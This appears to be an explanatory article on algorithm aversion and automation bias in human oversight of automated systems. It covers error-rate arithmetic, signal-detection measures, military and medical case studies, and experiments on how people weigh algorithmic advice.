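# Algorithm Aversion and Automation Bias in Human Oversight of AI

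## The two ways an overseer can be wrong

A human overseer can accept, change or reject an automated system's output before it takes effect, or watches the system run and can intervene. For example, a radiologist looks again at a scan that software has marked as clear, or a programmer approves or rejects code that an AI model wrote. Many organisations count on overseers to catch the system's mistakes.

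Overseers fail in two opposite ways, by overriding correct outputs and by letting through wrong ones. Psychologists and engineers have studied both failures for decades, mostly in separate fields and under separate names. *Algorithm aversion* is the habit of rejecting good machine advice, and *automation bias* is the habit of following a machine instead of checking.

### Four outcomes

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pharmacist reviews 1,000 doses recommended by software, of which 950 are right and 50 are wrong. The pharmacist compares each dose with the patient's notes and sends any doubtful one back to the doctor. This check raises doubts about 40 of the wrong doses and 95 of the right ones.

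| | Pharmacist accepts | Pharmacist overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Dose is right** | Correct acceptance: the patient gets the right dose (855) | Wrong override: the patient waits, or ends up with a worse dose (95) |
| **Dose is wrong** | Wrong acceptance: the patient gets a harmful dose (10) | Correct override: the pharmacist stops a harmful dose (40) |

The rate of wrong override, *u*, is the share of right outputs that the overseer rejects or changes, which here is 95 out of 950, or 10%. The rate of wrong acceptance, *o*, is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer lets through, which here is 10 out of 50, or 20%. Researchers also call these errors under-reliance and over-reliance. Since *u* is calculated only from right outputs and *o* only from wrong ones, neither rate can be worked out from the other.

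The table leaves out two complications. A correct override can still lead to a bad decision, since the pharmacist may reject one wrong dose and choose another. The absence of an alert also counts as an output, because it in effect approves the prescription. If the software raises no alert about two drugs that clash and the pharmacist also misses the clash, the pharmacist has accepted a wrong output.

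Ten patients got a harmful dose, but nothing so far shows that the pharmacist was biased. Of the 865 doses that raised no doubt, 10 were wrong, a little over 1%. A careful person with that evidence would accept them and occasionally be mistaken. The 95 needless calls to the doctor are defensible too, because 40 of the 135 doubtful doses were wrong and a needless call does much less harm than an overdose. A bias is a systematic departure from what the available evidence supports. The pharmacist would be biased if they routinely accepted doses that looked wrong because the software had recommended them, or returned doses that looked fine because no human had recommended them. To tell bias from bad luck, a researcher needs to know what the overseer could see at the time, as well as how the case turned out.

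### Names for the tendencies

*Algorithm aversion* is a tendency to reject algorithmic advice that would improve the decision, or that the same person would have accepted from a human. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey coined the name in a 2015 study of people who had watched a forecasting algorithm make mistakes. A person can meet one of these criteria without meeting the other. For example, a pharmacist who ignores everyone's advice makes worse decisions as a result, but would have rejected the same advice from a doctor.

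*Algorithm appreciation* is the tendency to give advice more weight when it is said to come from an algorithm than from a person. This is not necessarily a mistake, because the algorithm may well be the better adviser.

*Automation bias* is a tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) explains that it typically takes two forms. In a commission error, the person acts on a wrong recommendation. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. A related problem, *complacency*, is checking an automated system less than its reliability and the stakes warrant. Complacency concerns how hard someone looks rather than what they do with the cue, but it overlaps a good deal with automation bias in practice.

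These terms all differ slightly from trust. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats trust as a state of mind and reliance as something a person does. A tired clerk may approve an output to save time without trusting it.

The same person could show both aversion and automation bias in different situations. Kahn and colleagues only partly reject the idea that the two are opposite ends of one scale. They argue that someone strongly prone to automation bias cannot also be strongly averse, but that someone free of automation bias need not be averse. The first claim looks doubtful once the situation varies. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, reported that operators often both under-use automated aids and rely on them too much. Chugunova and Sele (2020), in *We and It*, reviewed 118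 experiments and found people willing to rely, even over-rely, on algorithmic support but resistant to handing the decision over entirely.

### Where the two lines of research began

Research on algorithm aversion grew out of studies comparing experts with formulas. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl collected about twenty comparisons between clinicians' predictions and statistical ones, on questions such as how a patient would fare or whether a parolee would reoffend. In nearly all of them the formula did at least as well as the clinician. Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that even crude formulas that weight every factor equally tend to predict better than experts. These findings did not explain why professionals still preferred their own judgment.

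Research on automation bias began in control rooms and cockpits, where the concern was that people would rely on automation too much rather than too little. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, who usually spends long stretches watching and occasionally handles an emergency. Automation also takes away the daily practice that would prepare the operator for that emergency, so operators of automated plants need more training than before. In the 1990s, flight-simulator experiments tested whether pilots would make errors by following an automated aid.

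Each tradition concentrated on one row of the table. Meehl's successors found people refusing good advice because they mostly studied advice that was better than the person's own judgment. Bainbridge's successors studied machines at the moment they broke down, so they found people going along with the machine's errors. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) brought both failures into one scheme, using "disuse" for neglecting automation that would help and "misuse" for relying on it too much. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gave a real case of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

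### Iran Air Flight 655

The case that writers on military AI often cite as a wrong override is less clear-cut than its reputation suggests. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas on a scheduled flight to Dubai. Seven minutes later, two of the ship's missiles destroyed the plane, with about 290 people on board. In Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, and the crew rejected this output.

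The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) does not support that version. Aegis combines radar, computers and displays to track many aircraft at once. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his endorsement that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. Its radar operators could not even judge a contact's size.

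The system recorded the plane's path and its transponder code, the automatic reply an aircraft gives to a radio query. The ship's data tapes show that the plane climbed steadily, reaching 13,500 feet at the moment of impact, and replied only in Mode III, which any civil or military aircraft can use. These readings were consistent with an airliner but did not prove that the plane was one.

The crew came to believe something else in two steps. First, about three minutes into the flight, an operator saw a momentary Mode II reply with a code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14 fighters, and announced an F-14. The investigators' probable explanation was that the operator had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The device that displayed the replies did not follow a selected aircraft automatically, so it kept receiving replies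 from near the airfield, where a military plane on the ground could have sent the code. The main system never recorded a Mode II code for the airliner.

Less than a minute before the captain fired, another operator began calling out that the aircraft was descending. That operator's console would have shown it climbing. The captain's chief adviser on air defence passed the report on without checking the console in front of him. "I reacted to people," he testified, meaning colleagues he knew to be reliable. The large screens the captain watched could not show altitude in real time.

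Navy medical officers suggested that stress had led the crew to fit the data to the story they expected, which the officers called "scenario fulfillment". Several of the crew remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet, which the aircraft did pass through as it fell, 33 seconds after the first missile struck. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that the false descent had also appeared in Crowe's first public account, which described the plane as diving when investigators found it had been climbing.

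The investigators thought the captain might not have fired had he used the system as his only source, so this was a wrong override in the loose sense that he acted on a mistaken human report instead of correct machine data. But there is no sign that anyone weighed the displayed altitude and distrusted it. The people who mattered did not look at it, so this was not algorithm aversion. The F-14 label began with a machine readout that an operator attached to the wrong aircraft and others then accepted without checking, which is closer to automation bias.

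The reviewing officers also disagreed about how much the altitude mistake mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted it, because an aircraft nine miles away at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. If Crowe was right, even close attention to the system might not have saved the flight.

### The Tornado over Kuwait

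Wrong acceptance has a clearer example. On the night of 22 March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both of its crew. Patriot is a highly automated ground-based system for intercepting aircraft and missiles. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes what happened. As the jet began its descent, its flight profile matched the very broad criteria that Patriot's computer used for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar. The Patriot crew saw a missile symbol that appeared to be heading straight for them. They queried the aircraft's transponder and got no answer, most likely because of a power fault that the airmen didn't know about. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired. If they had waited, the computer would probably have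 reclassified the track as the jet's path changed.

This was a commission error, but it is harder to say whether it was also a bias. The soldiers followed their rules of engagement, and the silent transponder was consistent with the symbol on the screen. But the British board of inquiry found that their training had taught crews to react quickly and trust the system, with little attention to false alarms.

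Yet false alarms were to be expected. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, counted nine ballistic missile engagements during the campaign, amid some 41,000 coalition aircraft flights. A system that mistook one flight in 4,500 for a missile would have produced about as many false missiles as real ones. Operators taught to take the symbol at face value in such traffic were going against the evidence, but the error came more from the institution that taught them than from the three or four people at the console.

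### Why one error cannot be treated alone

A rule that a person must approve each output lets that person block right outputs as well as wrong ones. In the pharmacy, the pharmacist stopped 40 harmful doses and delayed 95 good ones. If the software improved until only 10 doses in 1,000 were wrong, and the pharmacist's error rates stayed the same, the pharmacist would stop 8 harmful doses and delay 99 good ones. The rule may still be worthwhile if overdoses kill patients and delays only annoy them, but judging that requires counting both the harmful doses stopped and the good doses delayed.

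Official guidance tends to cover automation bias but not algorithm aversion. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, calls for states to train personnel to reduce the risk of automation bias. Kahn and colleagues argue that algorithm aversion can do as much harm in practice. They suggest this imbalance arises partly because people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action.

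The changes to Patriot operations after the Tornado incident show how correcting one error can lead to another. In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on the system since the late 1970s, writes that commanders wanted a second look before any further launch. Units therefore put their launchers on standby but left the engagement software in automatic mode. Later, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. Because the software was still in automatic mode, the order allowed it to fire, and a Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F-18. The added human step had not made anyone better at telling a false track from a real one, and it meant that an ordinary order could now trigger a launch, which the officer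 did not know or had forgotten.

The Air Force then withdrew the batteries' authority to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This guarded against another wrong acceptance. But a ballistic missile often arrives before approval can, so a battery that had correctly detected one might have had to let it land. Hawley judged that the decision "took Patriot out of the fight". No more ballistic missiles came during the campaign, so the situation in which the restriction would have led to deaths never arose.

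## How the two errors are measured and traded off

Whether a human check improves outcomes depends on the overseer's rates of wrong acceptance (*o*) and wrong override (*u*), the machine's error rate (*e*), and how serious each kind of error is.

### When review adds more errors than it removes

Suppose a machine produces 1,000 outputs, of which 5% are wrong. A reviewer catches 60% of the wrong ones (*o* = 0.4) and overrides 10% of the right ones (*u* = 0.1). Suppose too that the reviewer corrects every error they catch and replaces every right output they override with a wrong one, as must happen when a question has only two possible answers.

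The machine alone makes 50 errors. The reviewer fixes 30 of them and misses 20, but also wrongly changes 95 of the 950 correct outputs. That leaves 115 errors, more than twice as many as without the reviewer.

In general, a fraction *eo* of all outputs are errors that the reviewer lets through, and a fraction (1 − *e*)*u* are right outputs that the reviewer spoils. Review reduces errors if these add up to less than *e*:

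*eo* + (1 − *e*)*u* < *e*

Moving *eo* to the right-hand side and dividing by *eu* gives the break-even condition:

(1 − *o*)/*u* > (1 − *e*)/*e*

The left side is how many times more likely the reviewer is to override a wrong output than a right one, here 0.6/0.1 = 6. The right side is the number of right outputs for each wrong one, here 19. To break even while still catching 60% of the errors, the reviewer could override only about 3.2% of the right outputs. With the original override rates, the reviewer would be useful if the machine were wrong more than about 14% of the time. If only 1% of the machine's outputs were wrong, the ratio the reviewer must exceed would rise from 19 to 99.

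Overriding too many outputs can also make a reviewer less accurate than the machine, however well they choose which ones to override. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) proved this for decisions with two options in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*. If the machine is 95% accurate, anyone who overrides more than 10% of its outputs must be less accurate than the machine. The reviewer above overrides 125 outputs in 1,000. Even if those included all 50 wrong outputs, the reviewer would correct 50 errors and introduce 75.

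So far each error has counted the same. If one does more harm than the other, the right side of the condition must be multiplied by the harm of a wrong override divided by the harm of a missed error. This reviewer prevents 30 missed errors but makes 95 wrong overrides, so review is worthwhile only if a missed error is more than 95/30, or about 3.2, times as harmful as a wrong override. An overdose is surely that much worse than a needless call to a doctor, but in other jobs the ratio is much less obvious. The calculation also leaves out the reviewer's time.

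### Sensitivity and the override threshold

The obvious remedy is to tell the reviewer to override less. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to describe how people tell signal from noise, predicts the effect of that instruction. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the theory to checking AI-assisted work.

In the model, each output looks suspicious to the reviewer to some degree. Wrong outputs look more suspicious than correct ones on average, but the two groups' levels of suspicion overlap. The simplest version assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve in each group, with the same spread. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The override threshold is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer overrides the output.

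Both error rates together reveal the reviewer's sensitivity:

*d′* = *z*(1 − *o*) − *z*(*u*)

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For this reviewer, *z*(0.6) is 0.25 and *z*(0.1) is −1.28, so *d′* is about 1.53. A *d′* of zero would mean that the reviewer overrode right and wrong outputs at the same rate.

If the reviewer becomes more reluctant and overrides only 1% of right outputs, with the same sensitivity, they catch only about 21% of the wrong ones. About 39 errors get through and the reviewer adds about 10, for a total of 49, which is far fewer than 115 but only one fewer than with no reviewer.

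| Reviewer | Right outputs overridden (*u*) | Wrong outputs caught (1 − *o*) | Errors left in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 50 |
| *d′* = 1.53 | 0.4% | 13% | 47 |
| *d′* = 1.53 | 1% | 21% | 49 |
| *d′* = 1.53 | 10% | 60% | 115 |
| *d′* = 1.53 | 23% | 79% | 229 |
| *d′* = 3.0 | 1% | 75% | 22 |

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Only the reviewer in the last row makes fewer errors of both kinds than the original reviewer, which requires better sensitivity.

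The best threshold for overriding depends on how often the machine is wrong and how bad each kind of error is. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a formula for it. If both errors count equally, a reviewer should override only when the evidence is at least 19 times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one, because there are 19 right outputs for each wrong one. This threshold produces the row with 47 errors, the fewest that a reviewer with this sensitivity can leave. If a missed error is 20 times as bad as a wrong override, the required ratio drops to just under 1, and the reviewer should override about 23% of right outputs. A reviewer who overrides 10% of right outputs is therefore overriding far too often if the errors count equally, but too rarely if missed errors are 20 times as bad.

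These predictions depend on the bell curves. Some errors may leave no trace that a reviewer could notice, such as an invented figure in an otherwise sound report, in which case lowering the threshold would catch fewer errors than the table suggests. Small samples are also a problem, because a reviewer who catches four errors out of four has a calculated sensitivity of infinity. Analysts usually avoid this by adding half an error to the number caught and one to the total, which turns 100% into 90%.

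*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) shows why it helps to measure the threshold separately. Benk and Miller asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a group with a particular theme. Some participants worked alone, while others saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Those who saw recommendations needed less evidence before they said the theme was there, and the shift was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups, so counting right answers would not have revealed the change. People who knew more about the task had better sensitivity, but their threshold was no different. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, but that is a strong conclusion to draw from a study of members of the public solving word puzzles.

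### Whether the machine changed the person's mind

A doctor who accepts a machine's wrong diagnosis might have made the same mistake alone, or might have had the right answer and changed it after seeing the machine's. The rate *o* includes both cases. To separate them, researchers ask the doctor for a diagnosis before showing the machine's, then let the doctor revise it.

When the answer is a number, they calculate the weight of advice:

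weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a forecaster first predicts 100 sales, sees an algorithm's prediction of 140 and settles on 110, the weight given to the advice is 10/40, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means the forecaster ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate. A high weight is not necessarily good, since the advice may be bad. Researchers can test directly for aversion or appreciation by labeling identical advice as coming from either an algorithm or a person and comparing the average weights.

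For questions with right and wrong answers, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed two measures in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switched to the right answer when they were first wrong and the AI was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often people kept their answer when they were first right and the AI was wrong. Perfect reliance would score 100% on both.

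Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. With plain AI advice, participants switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one 30% of the time, and kept a right answer despite wrong advice 72% of the time. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its verdict, the first rate rose to 39% and the second stayed about the same, at 69%. Schemmer and colleagues interpreted this as a real improvement rather than a trade of one error for the other. However, the rise was only just statistically significant, and final accuracy was 56%, compared with 50% for guessing.

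Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) calculated similar figures in *Beyond AI advice* for ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. People disagreed with the AI about a third of the time. When they did, they mostly kept their first answer, whether the AI was right or wrong. They switched to the AI's answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and kept their own in 80% of the cases where it was wrong.

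Berger and colleagues compared this with letting a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, break the tie. Tiebreakers sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right but rejected its answer in only 47% of those where it was wrong. Overall accuracy was still about 4.5 percentage points higher, because the AI was right in most disagreements.

A rough calculation from these averages gives a *d′* of about 0.43 for the people who took advice and 0.48 for the tiebreakers. This suggests that most of the gain came from siding with the AI more often rather than from better distinguishing its good answers from its bad ones. Siding with the AI more often would not work for every task. On book reviews, where the people and the AI were both accurate, the advised group could have caught up only by getting much better at telling good answers from bad ones.

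Schoeffer and colleagues point out drawbacks to asking people for a first answer. People may cling to the answer they gave, and in many real jobs they make no separate decision before seeing the machine's output. Asking for a first answer is still the standard method. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) found it in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed. They also found three competing vocabularies, in which following the AI to the right answer after starting out wrong is called "appropriate reliance", "correct AI reliance" or "beneficial over-reliance".

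### Comparing people with the best they could have done

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, to allow for the errors that even a careful overseer would make.

In 100 invented cases, a person and an AI disagree and one of them must be right. The evidence can be used to sort the cases into two groups of 50. The AI is right 90% of the time in the first group and 30% of the time in the second. Always following the AI would give 60 right answers and always following the person would give 40, so the baseline is 60, the better of the two. An ideal decision-maker would follow the AI in the first group and the person in the second, and get 45 + 35 = 80 right answers.

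Now suppose the person follows the AI in 60 cases, 40 from the first group and 20 from the second. On average this yields 64 right answers, 16 short of the ideal. Someone who followed the AI 60 times but picked the cases as well as possible would get 76 right, so 4 of the 16 answers are lost by following it 60 times instead of 50. Guo and colleagues call this *reliance loss*. The other 12 are *discrimination loss*, the answers lost by following the AI in the wrong cases. They express both as shares of the 20-answer gap between baseline and ideal, which here gives 20% and 60%.

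Guo and colleagues used this distinction to reinterpret an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues on law-school admission questions. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to help because they made people rely too much on the AI. Guo and colleagues agreed that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but found that this accounted for very little of the loss in performance. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. If so, a general warning to trust the AI less would have achieved almost nothing.

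Another reanalysis, of a hotel-review experiment by Lai and Tan, found that the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their opinions. Failing to beat the AI in such an experiment is therefore little evidence that people relied on it badly.

The ideal is difficult to estimate when every case is a different text, because a benchmark fitted to the results can incorporate answers that nobody could have worked out. This inflates discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues used such a benchmark for their main figures. They also repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which gives a more cautious estimate, and report that their conclusions held.

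Schoeffer and colleagues use a simpler method that doesn't require people to answer before seeing the AI's output. They separate how often people accept the AI's outputs from how well they choose which ones to accept. Suppose an AI is 70% accurate, and people who accept half its outputs at random get 50% of decisions right. One redesign lowers acceptance to 30%, and people accept only correct outputs. Another raises acceptance to 90%, and people override only correct outputs. Both produce 60% accuracy, although people choose perfectly under the first design and as badly as possible under the second.

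### Where measurements mislead

Many misreadings of this research come from dividing by the wrong total. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 68 clinicians, mostly nurses, each judged AI recommendations for 21 fictional patients. They accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations, so *o* was 50%, and rejected 112 of the 680 right ones, so *u* was 16.5%. As shares of all 1,428 decisions, these errors were 26% and 8%. A reader who mistook 26% for *o* would think the clinicians had caught about three-quarters of the wrong recommendations, when they had caught half.

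A combined score can mislead in a similar way. When a machine is usually right, people who accept more of its advice make more correct choices, even if they are no better at spotting its mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points. But participants overrode wrong advice 38% of the time with explanations and 40% without, and the explanations made them no more selective about which advice to follow.

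Questionnaires about trust are a poor substitute for observing behaviour. Choudhury and colleagues found that the clinicians rated wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower for trust on a seven-point scale, yet still accepted half of them. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI followed its advice more often, but their answers accounted for only 18% of the variation in behaviour.

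A more serious problem is that the machines in experiments are wrong far more often than most machines in use. Schemmer and colleagues used an AI that was 86% accurate but chose examples so that half its advice was wrong. In the clinicians' experiment, 11 of every 21 recommendations were wrong. Researchers do this because, at a 5% error rate, a participant who judged 20 outputs would see about one mistake, which is far too few to estimate *o*.

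However, the results do not carry over directly to a machine with a different error rate. If rejecting a right recommendation always led to a wrong decision, the clinicians' review would have cut errors from 52% of cases to 34%. With the same *o* and *u* and a machine that was wrong 5% of the time, review would have raised errors from 5% to 18%. In practice, *o* and *u* would probably change too. The clinicians learned after each case whether the recommendation had been right, and they gained or lost the same number of points for either kind of decision, so overriding freely was sensible with a machine that was wrong about half the time. If the machine were usually right, they might override less but also check less carefully, as people tend to when errors are rare.

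Participants and stakes also differ from those in real use. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies used novices and 7 simulated the AI. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies with crowd workers. Of the 88 that described the parts of their payment scheme, 41 mentioned a base payment but no bonus. Under a flat fee, participants lose nothing by answering carelessly, so such studies are weak evidence about people who could lose a patient or a job.

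Measuring either error rate requires knowing the correct answer. Ibrahim and colleagues note that a language model's output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion, and that people now consult these models about life choices and ethical questions that have no agreed answer. In such cases, researchers can still measure how much the advice influenced someone, but not whether it should have. For some tasks, they can instead judge whether following the advice would have improved on the person's first answer, as *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) does. Advice can then count as worth taking without being perfect, but someone must still decide which of the two answers is better.

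## Why people override outputs that are right

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from five studies with 2,367 participants, reported by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). People turned down a statistical model that would have earned them more money than human forecasts, and they did so more often after seeing it make forecasts.

### Losing confidence after seeing mistakes

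In three of the studies, participants acted as business school admissions officers. They used eight facts about each past student, such as test scores and work experience, to predict the student's performance as a percentile of the class. A model built on the same kinds of facts also made predictions. In the other two studies, participants ranked US states from 1 to 50 by the number of departing airline passengers.

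Four of the studies randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made practice forecasts and learned the true answers. Another saw the model's forecasts and the true answers, a third saw both sets of forecasts, and a control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or a person's would determine their bonus. That person was the participant in most of the studies, but in one it was a stranger who had taken part earlier. The remaining study showed everyone both sets of forecasts and varied how the bonus worked.

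Human forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's for students and 90–97% more for states. In the first admissions study, participants would have earned an average of $1.78 by betting on the model and $1.38 by betting on themselves. Of the participants who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better. Yet in all four studies, people who had seen the model's results chose it less often than people who had not. Seeing the human's larger errors did not significantly reduce how often people chose the human.

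The size of the effect varied considerably across studies. Based on the published test statistics, the correlation between seeing both sets of results and rejecting the model was about 0.38 in the first admissions study, but only 0.12 and 0.15 in the two airline studies, where the model's lead was much larger. In the smaller airline study, the effect was no longer statistically significant among people who had seen the model do better. In the larger one, most participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to forecast perfectly chose it, but fewer did so if they had seen its results (55%) than if they had not (63%).

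Dietvorst and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. The ratings from the first study, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot), fit this:

| What participants had seen | Confidence in the model | Confidence in themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Neither set of results | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Their own results | 3.17 | 2.47 |
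| The model's results | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 |

People's confidence in the model fell significantly in all four studies after they saw its results, while their confidence in the human fell significantly in only one, where the human was a stranger.

But people also started with higher expectations of the model than of themselves. In the larger airline study, the control group expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states perfectly and themselves to rank 17. The real figures were 6 and 2. Participants who saw both sets of results expected about 16 and 9, which were roughly half the control group's figures but still far too optimistic. On this measure, people were no harsher on the model than on themselves. Much of the lost confidence corrected expectations that had been too high, and the mistake was then choosing the worse forecaster.

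Confidence also does not fully explain why people bet on the human. After seeing the model's results, people were on average about as confident in the model as in the human, and most people who rated the two equally bet on the human.

### Wanting a perfect answer

One explanation for this tie-breaking is that people treat human judgment as the default and ask whether the machine is good enough to replace it. Chicago Booth, Dietvorst's business school, describes a study in which participants stuck with human forecasts even though they believed the algorithm would do better. They had learned that the algorithm usually missed their performance goal, but they did not judge the human forecasts by that goal, which those forecasts would have missed more often.

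Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) proposed a second explanation in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, which is that people have *diminishing sensitivity to error*. An increase in a forecast's error from 0 to 2 bothers them more than an increase from 10 to 12.

A worse forecaster can be more attractive to people who mind each additional unit of error less than the last. Suppose an algorithm's sales forecast is off by 4 units every week, while a manager's is exactly right half the time and off by 10 otherwise. The manager's average error is 5, so the algorithm is better if every unit of error counts the same. But if dissatisfaction equals the square root of the error, it is √4 = 2 every week with the algorithm and averages half of √10, or about 1.6, with the manager. Someone with these preferences would pick the manager, accepting a larger average error for a better chance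 of being exactly right.

Across nine studies with 4,820 participants, Dietvorst and Bharti found that people preferred forecasting methods whose performance varied more, all else being equal, and were less willing to use even the best possible algorithm when outcomes were harder to predict. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes experiments in which participants switched towards their own predictions when uncertainty increased, even though greater uncertainty made a perfect forecast less likely for both humans and machines. They did so even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average, because they thought their own forecasts had a better chance of being perfect.

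The preference for a better chance of being exactly right over a smaller average error also appears when no algorithm is involved. Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, showed 250 people how many spotted petals each of 35 flowers had and asked them to predict the number on the next flower. The average was 3.2, the median was 4, and the most common number was 5. 68% of participants predicted 5 or very close to it. 5 had the best chance of being exactly right, though 4 would have given a smaller error on average. In two similar studies, people who were better with numbers were more likely to answer this way, so confusion is unlikely to be the cause. Dietvorst suggests several other causes, including that people may remember forecasts only as "right", "almost right" or "wrong", and that they have long experience of contests that reward only the winner.

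Whether this preference is a mistake depends on the consequences of errors. It suits a quiz that pays only for exact answers but would be expensive for a shop that loses money on every unsold item. Even someone who cares only about perfect answers, though, needs a reason to think the human will give more of them. In the airline task, the model was exactly right for 12% of states and the human for 4%, and participants in every group rated the model as more likely to be perfect. Diminishing sensitivity alone therefore cannot explain the 2015 results. It is a better explanation in fields such as investing or medicine, where exactly right answers are rare and people can more easily imagine that their own next judgment will be exactly right.

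### Advice from an algorithm that nobody has seen fail

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found instead that people tended to give advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. Participants revised their estimates after receiving advice. Everyone in an experiment got the same number, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from one or more people. The table gives the average weight of advice, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (fully adopted).

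| Task | Participants | Advice from people | Advice from an algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Predict a song's position in the charts | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predict how much one person would like another as a date | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Guess a weight again, with students | 154* | 0.35 | 0.50 |

*About a third of these participants instead chose their adviser, and 75% of them picked the algorithm.

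Logg and colleagues described the dating experiment to 119 researchers, most of them recruited through a mailing list for the study of judgment. On average, the researchers wrongly predicted that people would give the human advice more weight.

People may prefer the algorithm partly because they reasonably expect its advice to be better. In the last experiment in the table, the human adviser was one other participant, and many people would expect an algorithm to draw on more than one person's guess. In the first experiment, however, both descriptions made clear that the advice came from earlier participants' estimates, and people still gave the algorithm's advice 50% more weight.

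These findings are compatible with the 2015 ones. Logg and colleagues gave participants no information about past performance, and the 2015 control groups, which also had none, mostly preferred the model or were indifferent. The 2015 paper concerned what happens once people see an algorithm err, although later writers often cited it as evidence of a general dislike of algorithms. The studies also asked for different kinds of response. Dietvorst and colleagues required an all-or-nothing choice, while someone adjusting an estimate can take only some of the advice. Most of the 2015 participants also chose between the model and themselves, a difference that matters a great deal.

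### Overweighting one's own opinion

To isolate this last difference, Logg and colleagues reused the airline task with 403 people who had seen no results. Among those choosing between the algorithm and another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% of those choosing between it and their own estimate. Confidence in the algorithm was about the same in both groups. The shift came from people's greater confidence in their own estimates, which they rated at 2.86 out of 5, compared with 2.53 for a stranger's.

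People discount human advice for the same reason. If two people are equally good at a task and make independent errors, the average of their estimates tends to be more accurate than either estimate, so each should usually move halfway towards the other. In practice, people move about 30–35% of the way. Someone who gives an algorithm a weight of 0.4, moving 40% of the way towards its estimate, is giving it more weight than most human advisers get, but that may still be too little.

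In a further experiment with 671 people, some received the estimate of one randomly chosen person, and others received an algorithm's estimate based on 314 people. Participants gave the single person's estimate a weight of 0.24, when the best weight was about 0.5, and the algorithm's estimate a weight of 0.34, when it should have been nearly 1. They showed algorithm appreciation by giving the algorithm more weight than the person, but they also under-used the algorithm by a wider margin.

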